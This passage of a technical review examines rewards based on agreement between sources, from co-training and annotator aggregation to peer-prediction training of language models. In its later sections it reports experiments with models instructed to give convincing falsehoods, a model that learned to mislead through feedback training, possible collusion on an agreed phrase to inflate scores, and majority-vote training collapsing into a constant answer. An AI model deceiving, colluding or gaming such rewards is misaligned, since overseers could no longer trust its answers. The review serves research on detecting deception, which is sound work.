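The organiser must also observe S accurately. Suppose that Alice and Bob always copy S, but she sees only a proxy that matches S on 90% of tosses. Given the proxy, the copiers still share 0.469 bits, while independent readers share 0.065. The reward for copying is therefore about seven times the reward for reading, even though she has removed most of the shared cause. Reading earns more only if the proxy matches S on at least about 99.4% of tosses.

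For this reason, conditioning on S is much easier when the sources share a model that everyone can consult than when they share training data. If reviewers have access to the same model, the organiser can put each case to that model herself and condition on its answer. If two models learned from the same text, S is whatever that text leads a model to believe about the case, and the organiser can't look this up even if she has a copy of the text. She could ask a third model trained on the same text, but its answer would be only a proxy for S.

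Conditioning on the wrong variable can even create a reward for unrelated reports. If Alice and Bob each toss their own coin and report the result, they earn nothing. But if the organiser conditions on a record of whether the two reports match, Alice and Bob earn a full bit, because anyone with the record and Alice's report can work out Bob's. The record plays the same role as Y in the example of the code and the key. An average rating or a published consensus can have a similar effect if it includes the two reports. The organiser should therefore condition on what the reporters saw before they reported, not on summaries of their reports.

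Kong and Schoenebeck did not test any of these mechanisms on people. They suggest a simple trial with two levels, in which some graders have 15 seconds per essay and others have time to grade carefully. The organiser would pay the second group for the information their grades have in common beyond what the quick grades contain. The quick grades could also come from a machine-learning program.

### Choosing whom to compare

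If the organiser can't observe the shared cause, she may still be able to compare each reporter with someone the cause doesn't affect. Each reporter needs only one such partner, and in *Water from Two Rocks* Kong and Schoenebeck suggest using side information about the reporters to find suitable pairs.

In the coin example, suppose the organiser pays Alice by comparing her report with that of Carol, who reports only her own reading and never sees S. Alice earns 0.096 bits whether she reports S or her own reading. Copying S no longer earns her more, but since it earns the same, she may still copy to save effort. If she can report both signals, she earns 0.145 bits. Her reading then adds 0.049 bits, which is exactly what it would earn if the organiser could condition on S.

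It would add the same amount if her partner reported both S and a reading, but her total payment would be 1.049 bits. So an organiser who compares Alice with Carol can multiply all the payments by seven on the same budget, which also multiplies the reward for doing the work by seven.

Carol is hard to identify. The estimates from the three-source formula would mislead the organiser, since they rank her as the worst of the three. The method of Jaffe and colleagues can identify a group of dependent reporters if there are enough reporters outside it for comparison. Otherwise the organiser has to rely on what she knows about people's backgrounds, such as where they trained or which tools they use.

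Reporters who can choose their own evidence may all choose the same evidence. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) analyses experts who want to influence a decision-maker and know he will compare their advice, though it doesn't involve payments for mutual information. If the experts' information is uncorrelated, the comparison can't expose a misleading recommendation. In equilibrium, they choose perfectly correlated information, which makes them credible and gives them their best possible payoff. Correlation through the truth helps the decision-maker in that setting, as it helps an organiser who pays for mutual information. But a mutual information reward would pay the experts just as much for sharing a source of error, so the organiser has a reason to assign the evidence herself.

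She can do so by withholding information, as Kong and Schoenebeck also suggest. If only one of the two forecasters knows the chief executive's sex, it can't add to what their reports share. Hiding it from the other doesn't reduce accuracy, because it has no bearing on success. Hiding the company's sales from one forecaster would also remove a shared source of mistakes, but it would make that forecaster less accurate.

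A developer can show one language model the features and another the survey. This removes the prompt as a shared cause, but both models still use what they learned in training. If both have learned that companies in a certain city usually fail, and both the features and the survey mention the city, both forecasts will reflect that belief whether or not it is true.

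## Experiments with two views of the same data

An investor can't learn from the theorems how many cases she needs, or how much accuracy she loses when her sources share a cause. Researchers have studied both questions using data with known answers. They choose or construct the two views, hide most or all of the answers from the learner, and then measure its accuracy against the answers.

### Finding depth in random dots

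In 1992, Suzanna Becker and Geoffrey Hinton trained two neural networks to maximize the mutual information between their outputs. The inputs came from random-dot stereograms, pairs of images in which a sideways shift of the dots makes a surface look nearer or farther away. The networks received neighbouring patches of the same surface, where the dots were unrelated but the depth was similar. They therefore learned to output the depth without being given depth labels.

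Urbanczik analyses this method in *Learning Curves for Mutual Information Maximization*. The method needs two views because a single network that maximized the mutual information between its input and its output could just copy part of the input. The calculation is manageable because it requires probabilities only for the networks' outputs, not for the images. If each network has two possible outputs, these probabilities fit in a two-by-two table.

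Urbanczik proves that with unlimited data this method finds the common cause of the two views, if each view alone determines it and the views share nothing else. However, the researcher must choose the number of possible outputs. If the surface is either near or far but each network has four possible outputs, a network can use two different outputs for "near" without losing any mutual information. Which of the two it produces can depend on some irrelevant detail of its own patch.

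With limited data, the networks' outputs can agree on the training cases even when their inputs are unrelated. Urbanczik calculates when this happens for simple networks with very many adjustable weights, using an approximation from statistical physics. Suppose that each network has 1,000 weights and two possible outputs, and that their inputs are unrelated. With up to about 11,000 training cases, some setting of the weights makes the networks agree on every case while using each output half of the time. The measured mutual information is then one bit, the highest possible value, although the true value is zero.

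These coincidences can hide real structure. In one of Urbanczik's examples, where the inputs share 0.63 bits of information, networks that maximize the measured mutual information learn nothing about the common cause until they have about 22,000 cases, and then suddenly learn most of it. A researcher can detect false agreement by measuring the mutual information again on new cases, where it should fall to about zero. This test doesn't help with a shared cause, which would produce agreement on the new cases too.

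### Web pages and genes

The early co-training experiments rewarded plain agreement between the two predictors and started with a few labels. Blum and Mitchell used 1,051 web pages from four computer science departments, and 22% of the pages were course home pages. They set aside 263 pages for testing, labelled 12, and left the other 776 unlabelled. By the last round, the two predictors had added to the training set up to 240 pages that they had labelled themselves. The table gives the error rates, averaged over five random divisions of the pages.

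| | Words on the page | Words in links to the page | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 12 labelled pages | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| After co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Always answering "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%. Co-training halved the page predictor's error but barely changed the link predictor's. Blum and Mitchell attribute the smaller improvement to links having fewer words. The link predictor's labels could still help train the page predictor, since under conditional independence even poor labels are enough to learn from.

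The predictions in the last column come from multiplying the two predictors' probabilities. Conditional independence also requires dividing the product by the base rate. If each predictor gives a page a 50% chance of being a course page, multiplying alone gives 50% again. The correct answer is 78%, because each view separately raised the chance from the base rate of 22% to 50%.

These results show that the unlabelled pages helped, but they don't show that having two views helped. Blum and Mitchell compared co-training only with predictors trained on the 12 labelled pages, not with a method that used the same unlabelled pages without separating the views. They said that more experiments were needed to explain the results.

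In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, Nigam and Ghani (2000) found that when the features had a natural division into independent views, algorithms that used the division did better than algorithms that ignored it. When there was no natural division, co-training on an artificial one could still do better than not dividing the features at all. Co-training can therefore work without independent views, as one would expect from the theorems of Abney and of Balcan and colleagues, which replace independence with weaker conditions.

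Co-training can also make predictions worse. Krogel and Scheffer (2003), in *Effectiveness of Information Extraction, Multi-Relational, and Semi-Supervised Learning for Predicting Functional Properties*, tried it on yeast genes. They measured performance by the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

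Their first tasks were to predict what a gene's protein does and where in the cell it is found. They split the available features at random into two views and averaged the results over ten such splits. Co-training made no difference when they used all the labels, or when they used 150 positive and 335 negative labelled genes for one protein function, growth. With only five positive examples, which is when an investor would most want the method to work, performance fell as co-training went on.

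Another experiment used views that were intended to be less dependent on each other. The task was to predict whether deleting a gene would disturb a particular signalling pathway. One view contained facts extracted from research abstracts and data on which genes interact, and the other contained everything else. Performance did not improve over 200 rounds of co-training, and averaging the two predictors gave significantly worse results than using one of them. Random splits did more harm. With these, performance fell significantly when the positive class included genes that affected the whole cell, and seemed to fall when it included only genes specific to the pathway.

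The two kinds of split differ in the direction the theory predicts, but this is weak evidence about dependence. Krogel and Scheffer did not measure how dependent the views were under either split. The data also violate Blum and Mitchell's other assumption, that each view alone is enough to predict the answer. On the broader version of the pathway task, the facts from the abstracts alone scored 0.51, barely better than guessing. Only 83 of about 3,000 training genes were positive, so a few wrong labels could easily have outweighed the correct ones.

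At least some of the harm from co-training may have come from using unlabelled genes at all, and the two views may not have been the main problem. Krogel and Scheffer tried a method that uses unlabelled genes without dividing the features. The method chooses a boundary between positive and negative examples that stays as far as possible from all the data, labelled or not. With five positive examples, it lowered performance from 0.67 to 0.55 on one task and from 0.62 to 0.55 on another.

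### Annotators who copy each other

The theory of the f-mutual information gain came without experiments. *Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), co-written by Yuqing Kong, who helped to develop the theory, added experiments on images that several people had labelled. It treats the image as one source and all the annotators' labels together as the other. A neural network forecasts the true class from the image, and a second predictor, the aggregator, forecasts it from the labels. Training adjusts both to maximize the gain, without any true answers. Kong and Schoenebeck's formula then combines the two forecasts into one.

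The aggregator is deliberately simple. Each annotator's answer adds points to each class, and a standard formula turns the totals into probabilities. Training determines how many points each annotator's possible answers add to each class.

Cao and colleagues tested this on three sets of images: cats and dogs, everyday objects in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and lung nodules that are either benign or malignant (LUNA16). They simulated the annotators, so they knew exactly how the mistakes were related. There were three arrangements:

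1. The annotators make independent mistakes. In the easier version, there are five fairly good annotators. For cats and dogs, they are right between 60% and 90% of the time, depending on the annotator and the animal. In the harder version, there are ten weak ones, who are right only 55% of the time on cats and dogs and 20% of the time on the ten classes.
2. The same annotators work alongside others who give the same answer to everything, such as "cat". There are five of these in the easier version and 15 in the harder one.
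3. The same annotators work alongside others who copy one of two members of the original group. There are five copiers in the easier version and two in the harder one.

The extra annotators in the second and third arrangements provide no new information about the images, so an ideal method would be equally accurate in all three. In the second, majority voting labels every image as a cat because 15 of the 25 annotators always answer "cat".

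The most informative comparison is with AggNet, a 2016 method based on maximum likelihood. It also trains a network and an aggregator together, but assumes the annotators make independent mistakes. The table shows the accuracy of the combined forecasts on test images.

| | Max-MIG, independent mistakes | Max-MIG, with copiers | AggNet, independent mistakes | AggNet, with copiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
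| Cats and dogs, good annotators | 88.8% | 87.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| Ten classes, good annotators | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.0% |
| Lung nodules, good annotators | 94.6% | 92.6% | 91.1% | 65.1% |
| Cats and dogs, weak annotators | 74.0% | 70.8% | 71.3% | 61.1% |
| Ten classes, weak annotators | 75.6% | 72.5% | 74.8% | 29.0% |
| Lung nodules, weak annotators | 91.2% | 92.1% | 71.0% | 61.8% |

When annotators make independent mistakes, AggNet and Max-MIG perform about equally well on the cats and dogs and the ten classes. Copiers reduce AggNet's accuracy by between 9 and 46 percentage points. The largest drop is on the ten classes with weak annotators, where only two of the twelve annotators are copiers. On the lung nodules, AggNet does worse than always answering "benign", which would be right about 85% of the time. Max-MIG loses at most about three points, but this loss occurs on two of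 the three datasets with weak annotators, so copying is still slightly harmful in practice.

AggNet fails because it counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose two classes are equally common, Alice is right 80% of the time, and two other annotators copy her. Her answer should make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of the class she names. A method that treats the three answers as independent multiplies the odds and gets 64 to 1, enough to outweigh much better evidence. For the lung nodules with good annotators and copiers, AggNet's network is right 83.5% of the time from the image alone, and adding the annotators' labels reduces this to 65.1%. Adding the labels improves Max-MIG's accuracy in every setting.

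Cao and colleagues use an extreme example to show that more data wouldn't solve AggNet's problem. The image determines which of two equally common classes is correct. One annotator is always right, another answers by tossing a coin, and 99 more copy the coin-tosser. Maximum likelihood selects the model that gives the highest probability to all the labels. Under the independence assumption, a model with the correct classes has to treat the 100 identical answers as separate coin tosses, so its average log-likelihood is 100 × ln 0.5, or −69.3. A model that ignores the image and treats the coin toss as the true class has only two unpredictable answers, the coin-tosser's and the first annotator's, so it scores −1.39. Cao and colleagues give this second figure as −0.69, which leaves out the first annotator's answer, but the wrong model scores far higher with either figure.

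The coin is unrelated to the image, so an aggregator that follows it can't earn a positive mutual information gain on average. Copies of a competent annotator don't cause a problem either, because the aggregator can divide one annotator's points among all those who give her answer.

Max-MIG needs an extra assumption to do this with such a simple aggregator. A subset of the annotators must make independent mistakes, and their answers must contain all the information about the true class that the whole group's answers contain. Evidence from independent annotators can be added on a logarithmic scale, so a points system can represent the correct forecast. Everyone outside the subset can get zero points, however they depend on each other or on its members. Nobody has to know in advance who belongs to the subset. In the simulations, the original annotators always meet this assumption.

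In a real group, several junior doctors may have picked up the same habits from a senior doctor who labelled none of the images, and perhaps no points system could reconstruct what she would have said. A points system fails completely in the earlier example where two reports reveal Y only in combination, because neither report should earn points for either answer on its own. Cao and colleagues note that a sufficiently flexible aggregator would solve this problem, whatever the relationships among the annotators. But it would need more data to avoid fitting coincidences.

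The theorem for Max-MIG shows that the correct forecasts maximize the gain, but not that they are the only ones that do. With two sources, one set of forecasts can often become more extreme without lowering the gain if the other becomes less extreme. Cao and colleagues start training from the average of the annotators' labels, which probably helps the model settle on the intended names for the classes. They report how often the top-ranked class is correct, not whether the probabilities are right. If two classes are equally common, moving a forecast further from 50% doesn't change which class ranks first, so this error wouldn't show up in their results.

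The simulations also leave out dependence between the two sources given the true class, which is the kind that matters most for the reward. Each original annotator's mistakes depend only on the true class, so an annotator who sometimes calls cats dogs is no more likely to do so when a cat looks like a dog. The image and the labels are therefore conditionally independent in all three arrangements. All the copying takes place within one source, whereas the gain compares the two sources. If a blurred scan misled both the doctors and the network, or if the network had already learned from one of the doctors, the two sources would share mistakes, and the gain would reward those mistakes just as it rewards correct answers.

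Real annotators look at the images, so their labels could violate this assumption. Cao and colleagues ran one test with labels from real people, using the LabelMe dataset. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk had labelled 1,000 images, averaging about 2.5 labels per image, and were right 69.2% of the time. Max-MIG's network classified 86.4% of 1,688 other images correctly, compared with 85.2% for AggNet's and 80.4% for a network trained on majority votes. The lead over AggNet is much smaller than in the simulations with copiers. Perhaps few of these workers made the same mistakes, but the experiment did not measure this.

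### How much two views should share

Machine learning researchers who work with images often make both views themselves. In contrastive learning, for example, they may randomly crop and recolour the same photograph twice. A network then learns to give similar outputs for two views of the same photograph and different outputs for views of different photographs, much as the gain rewards agreement on the same case and penalizes it across cases. A common training objective is a lower bound on the mutual information between the views. The researchers use labels only afterwards, when they test how well a simple classifier can predict a photograph's category from the network's outputs.

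*What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020) found that the best views for training by maximizing mutual information are not those that share the most information. For many common ways of making views, accuracy was highest when the estimated mutual information between them was neither very high nor very low. Cropping and recolouring the images more aggressively reduced the mutual information and improved accuracy. A network trained with stronger changes of this kind reached 73.0% on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, which was then a record for a network of its type trained without labels.

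Two nearly identical crops of an image share the background, the lighting and the object's exact position, as well as its category. The network can do well in training by recording any of these. Crops that overlap too little may share none of the information that identifies the object. Tian and colleagues conclude that good views share the information the task requires and as little else as possible.

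Views that meet this ideal are independent given the category. As with the reward, the information two views share has two parts: their overlap about the category, and whatever they still share once the category is known. If each view alone contains everything the photograph reveals about the category, the first part is all of that information. According to Tian and colleagues, the views should share only that much in total, so the second part should be zero. The best views for a known task would therefore satisfy both of Blum and Mitchell's assumptions. For ImageNet's 1,000 categories, they would share at most about 10 bits, a tiny fraction of the information in a photograph.

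What counts as excess information depends on the task. Tian and colleagues give the example of predicting the time of day, which requires a network to pay attention to the lighting. For identifying the animal in a picture, the lighting is a distraction. The unlabelled photographs are the same for both tasks, so a network can't learn from them alone which of the information shared by two views a user wants. Tian and colleagues therefore also developed a method that uses some labels to learn which views to make.

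Once the views are fixed, the network is still trained to recover as much of the shared information as it can, so these results don't mean that training should stop before it reaches the maximum mutual information. The choice of views changes how much there is to recover. An organiser who compares the rewards of different pairs of sources therefore can't assume that the pair with the highest reward knows the most. The same was true of the reporters who copied a common model.

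It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the lower mutual information. Stronger changes to the photographs give the network more varied examples, which alone may help. The mutual information in these experiments is also an estimate, so it is more reliable for comparing pairs of views than for measuring how many bits they share.

A researcher who constructs the two views herself can crop the photographs more or add another annotator who copies, and measure the change in accuracy. The investor can't do this with a company's features and its survey, because whatever they have in common was there before she collected them. Even if she knows that two copiers among twelve annotators can ruin one method and barely affect another, she still doesn't know how many of her own annotators are copying. To find out, she would have to give them some questions with known answers and count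 how often they make the same mistakes.

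## Experiments that reward language models for predicting one another

A language model's answer can be hundreds of words long, so an organiser can't estimate K by counting. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses another language model to estimate it, and scores each answer by how much it helps that model predict other answers to the same question.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

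Each comparison involves a source, a target and an expert. The source and the target are two language models that have answered the same question. The expert is a third model, which forecasts the target's answer twice, once without the source's answer and once after reading it. The source earns

$$\ln P(\text{target}\mid\text{source})-\ln P(\text{target})$$

For example, if the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats. This score is the expert's estimate of ln K. If the expert's forecasts are correct, the average score is the mutual information between the two answers. The participants take turns as source and target, and only the source earns a score.

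The expert is a language model, so the organiser can measure the probability it assigns to the target's exact answer without asking it to write a forecast. The expert first reads three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers. For the forecast without the source, the organiser removes the source's answers from these examples too. The expert can therefore learn the target's usual style before making either forecast. The answers include reasoning and typically run to 300 to 1,000 words, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the final answer does.

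Schoenebeck and Yu designed the original scheme, in *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, for three people, such as friends who have watched a political debate and say who won. The expert is one of these friends and so already knows something about the debate. On average, the source's report therefore improves the expert's forecast by the mutual information between the source's and the target's signals, given what the expert already knows. If the expert could have worked out the source's report without seeing it, the report does not improve the forecast. The expert's own knowledge has the same effect as the low-effort signals in Kong and Schoenebeck's peer-grading mechanism, which pays graders only for the information they add to those signals.

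Schoenebeck and Yu prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that it pays the three people more in total than any other equilibrium, except those that consistently relabel the signals. They assume that any two different signals of one person lead to different forecasts of another's signal, for at least one signal the third person might have. To prove the result about total pay, they subtract three times the score of the first forecast from the source's payment. Qiu and colleagues subtract that score only once, giving up this result to make the scores more stable.

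### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about participants who each have a personal answer. Participants are honest if they report that answer, and deceptive if they follow some rule that changes it. The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of personal answers is. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average reward.

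Honesty is an equilibrium because, if everyone else is honest and the expert expects honesty, a participant's false report makes the expert's forecasts worse on average. The proof that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward uses the data processing inequality and assumes that the expert knows how the participants are misreporting and interprets their answers accordingly.

The expert in the experiments is a fixed model, which can't adjust in this way. Suppose the participants agree on a strange phrase, and the expert gives it a probability of one in a million before seeing the source use it and 90% afterward. Each participant then receives a reward of 13.7 nats. If the expert's predictions accounted for the agreement, the phrase would be likely from the start and the reward would be zero. From the three earlier answers, the expert could predict a phrase that never changes, but not one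 that varies with the question in a prearranged way. Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems don't cover collusion.

The theorems also don't guarantee that the personal answers are correct. In their conference slides, Qiu and colleagues ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but 3 seems obvious, and the people who set this question for the SAT in 1982 got it wrong. A participant that believes the answer is 3 and reports it is honest in the sense of the theorems. If all the participants make this mistake, honesty is still an equilibrium, and they all report 3.

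The second theorem drops the shared prior. Participants and experts may disagree about how likely the answers are, provided that their priors are independent draws from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough of both. With m experts and n participants, the requirement is

$$m,n\;\ge\;\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\right)$$

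$I_0$ is the largest possible absolute value of $\log K$, and $L_0$ bounds how far two priors can differ in the log probability of the same answer. $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that a participant can gain by deviating, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose both limits are 1, which allows probabilities to differ by a factor of 2.7, and that ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%. A question with four possible answers then requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, the number rises to about 1.6 million. A term with ε² in the denominator also appears in the published proof and would push these numbers higher. Most of the experiments use four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results. Qiu and colleagues found that adding participants or experts makes deception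 easier to detect, which is the direction the theorem predicts.

A larger group helps when its members disagree about what to expect. It doesn't help with a misconception that the whole population shares.

### What copies of one model earn

Many of the experiments use several copies of one model as participants, and each copy samples its words separately. An expert who knew the question, the instructions and exactly how likely the model was to give each answer would learn nothing about one copy's answer from another's, and would score every answer zero. Copies can score above zero only because the expert doesn't know what the model tends to say, and the source's answer is evidence of it.

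Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them 80% of the time. The expert has information about the strength of this preference, but not about which answer is more common. Before seeing anything, it gives each answer 50% probability. After seeing the source's answer, it gives a match 68% probability, as in the coin example, so the source earns 0.31 nats if the answers match and loses 0.45 nats if they don't.

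A copy that gives the popular answer matches another copy 80% of the time, so it earns 0.16 nats on average. A copy that gives the unpopular answer loses 0.30. The scores are the same whether the popular answer is right or wrong.

The model's preference is therefore a solution Z, since the copies' answers are independent given that preference. If the model usually prefers the right answer, rewarding its copies this way will usually favour the truth. But on a question where the model has learned a misconception, the copy that answers correctly gets the lowest score, and training on the scores would make the correct answer less common.

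### Retraining a deceptive model

Qiu and colleagues tested the reward on 37,079 questions in 85 domains from standard tests of mathematics, science, law, medicine, reading and other subjects. They turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. They instructed one copy to give false but very convincing answers, and removed any admissions of falsehood from its text. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about 60 times smaller.

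Qiu and colleagues first trained a copy of the Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, according to a graph they published without exact figures. For comparison, they asked a language model to grade each answer directly and trained on the grades. This recovered less accuracy, even when the grader had 7 billion weights.

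The result shows that a very weak model can supply a useful training signal. But three of the four participants were honest copies of the model from before the harmful training, so many of the preferred answers probably came from them, and the deceptive model could recover by learning to answer as they did. Qiu and colleagues report that the same training had little effect on ordinary models such as Llama, so the experiment provides no evidence that the reward can teach a model anything its copies hadn't already learned.

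They also conclude that the method withstands optimization pressure. However, the pairs of answers were fixed before training, so the model could not try new answers and discover which ones the expert rewarded too highly. For instance, training could not have produced an agreed-upon strange phrase.

### Weaker experts and deceptive majorities

The scores measure quality much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight expert to score three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and the larger models tended to score higher. They also compared average scores with average accuracy, with one data point for each model in each domain.

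| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

On general-knowledge questions, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that priors differ less in scientific subjects, but didn't test this explanation. The same pattern could arise if models share misconceptions about facts more often than mistakes in calculation.

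In another set of experiments, some copies of a model were told to be honest and others to deceive. The scores separated honest from deceptive participants better when the expert was much weaker than the participants, and they remained useful when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. A model that graded the answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times its size.

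Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can solve a case alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the testimony, so the witness's honesty matters much more. This fits Schoenebeck and Yu's theory, in which the source is rewarded only for what the expert doesn't already know. It also means an organiser can't assume that a better expert will give better scores.

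The pattern isn't uniform in a test with one honest and one deceptive participant. When the participants were copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, a SmolLM expert with 360 million gave the honest one the higher score on 80% of questions. A Qwen2.5 expert with 7 billion parameters did equally well on participants with 1.5 billion. But when the expert had 3 billion parameters and the participants had 7 billion, the honest one scored higher on only 44% of questions.

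The theory doesn't explain why the honest participant should win such a contest. Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed source can help the expert predict a less informed target, but not the reverse. However, mutual information and K are both symmetric, so neither depends on which answer comes first. If the expert's probabilities were consistent, two participants would therefore earn the same score on every question. Any difference between their scores probably comes from inconsistencies in the expert's forecasts, which may be useful but which the theorems don't cover.

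Qiu and colleagues also measured how well the scores predict whether an individual answer is correct. The participants were four models of different sizes, from half a billion to 8 billion weights.

| Weights in the expert or grader | Correlation of peer prediction scores with correctness | Correlation of direct grades with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
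| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

They attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. This can only be a small part of the explanation, because the correlation would still be 0.80 if half of the answers were correct and a score with a bell-shaped distribution separated them perfectly from the others. It also can't explain why the correlation becomes negative for the two largest experts. An organiser with a competent grader and no reason to fear deception would do better to use the grader directly.

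The experiments most relevant to models that share mistakes varied the number of deceivers among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-weight expert, the honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but the deceptive copies scored higher when there were two or three of them. The reward favoured the group's common behaviour, much as it did for the reporters who copied one model.

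The results were better with the 360-million-weight expert. Honest copies still had the advantage when two of the four were deceptive, and the evidence was mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also tested switching a single copy between honesty and deception while keeping the others' answers the same. With this expert, the copy received higher rewards overall when it was honest, even when most of the group was deceptive.

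This is encouraging, but the deceivers were told only to give false answers, and nothing required those answers to match. If two copies invent different falsehoods, one copy's answer may not help the expert predict the other's. A misconception from training would tend to produce the same false answer in every copy, which should be easier to predict and harder to detect.

Qiu and colleagues ran further experiments with models from different developers to check whether the method only rewards similarity to an honest majority. They used honest and deceptive versions of three models, one each from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. Weaker experts again separated honest from deceptive answers better. The same was true in an experiment with a model that was not instructed to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback. These runs show that the method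 doesn't need identical copies or an honest majority. However, because of the cost, the three-family experiment had only two runs, one with all six models and one with the three honest models and the deceptive Llama.

None of these experiments isolates the case where all copies of a model honestly make the same mistake. Someone could test it by selecting questions that every copy gets wrong in the same way, adding a correct answer from elsewhere, and checking which answer scores higher. The example with two possible answers suggests that the mistake would score higher.

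A participant also has no incentive to report knowledge that nobody else has. In the slides, Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group large and diverse, so that no participant can be sure of being the only one who knows something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but describe both as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a single model for both sides of the agreement. Their method, called internal coherence maximization, labels a set of cases so that the model can predict each label from all the others. The labels might say whether each of several thousand solutions to mathematics problems is correct. The method searches for labels that maximize the sum of

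$$\ln P(\text{label}\mid\text{case, all other labelled cases})$$

with a penalty for logical contradictions. The search typically starts from eight random labels and adds or revises one label at a time. It keeps every change that improves the total, and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels.

Unlike Qiu and colleagues' score, this sum doesn't subtract how predictable a label was to begin with. If every label is "true", each is easy to predict from the others and the sum reaches its maximum, which is naive agreement again. An entropy term like McAllester's would give such labels a score of zero, but Wen and colleagues use logical rules instead. For example, when the task is to say which of two replies is better, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. Without this rule, the method almost always gave every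 comparison the same label. This rarely happened when it judged answers to factual questions, where the rule was that two different answers can't both be true. That rule would still allow the method to label every answer false.

The results were close to those of training on correct labels.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
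| Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (labels from human annotators) |
| Telling which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

The second task is a useful test because the model could have given consistent answers by repeating popular misconceptions, but it mostly didn't repeat them. Wen and colleagues can't rule out that the model had seen the test questions in training, since Llama's training data isn't public. They point out that they also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using data that certainly wasn't in its original training data. On average, it matched an assistant trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which may make some of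 the same mistakes as Sonnet.

Labels can be internally coherent and still follow a different concept from the one the user wants. Wen and colleagues imagined a user who likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked the model to label which of two poems was better. Its labels matched the user's taste no more often than random guesses would. Here the user's taste is Y, and the model's own idea of a good poem is another solution, Z, that makes the labels just as easy to predict. The method can therefore bring out the concept the user wants when the model already has it.

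The mistakes in the labels aren't random either. Wen and colleagues got worse results with another set of labels that had the same overall accuracy but random errors. They suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. If so, its labels and its predictions share a cause, and we can't use their agreement to find where that understanding is wrong.

### Training on majority votes

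Another way to get more than one answer from a model is to ask it the same question repeatedly. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded every solution that reached it. After each update, the changed model generated the next set of solutions, which again determined the answers they were graded against.

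At first, this worked nearly as well as training with the true answers. It roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on three tests. With training problems from two collections, MATH and AIME, peak accuracy was about the same as with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, although the reward continued to rise. After 1,200 updates, the model had learned naive agreement, which earns the highest possible reward. It answered "1" to every problem and surrounded the answer with incoherent text.

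*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar collapse in a smaller Qwen model trained on science questions. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer. It could still work out the correct answer, but the majority reward no longer encouraged it to give that answer.

Penalizing agreement across different questions would give constant answers a score of zero, but it wouldn't solve a second problem with majority voting. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. Training can therefore raise accuracy on a question from 40% to 100% if the right answer is initially the most common, or reduce it from 30% to zero if the model initially gives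 one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Questions where the most common answer is initially right probably account for much of the early improvement. Where it is wrong, the answers still vary from question to question, so mutual information would reward them too.

Shafayat and colleagues tested several remedies for the collapse:

- Stopping early worked well. They set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their true answers, and accuracy on these peaked at about the same time as accuracy on the other tests.
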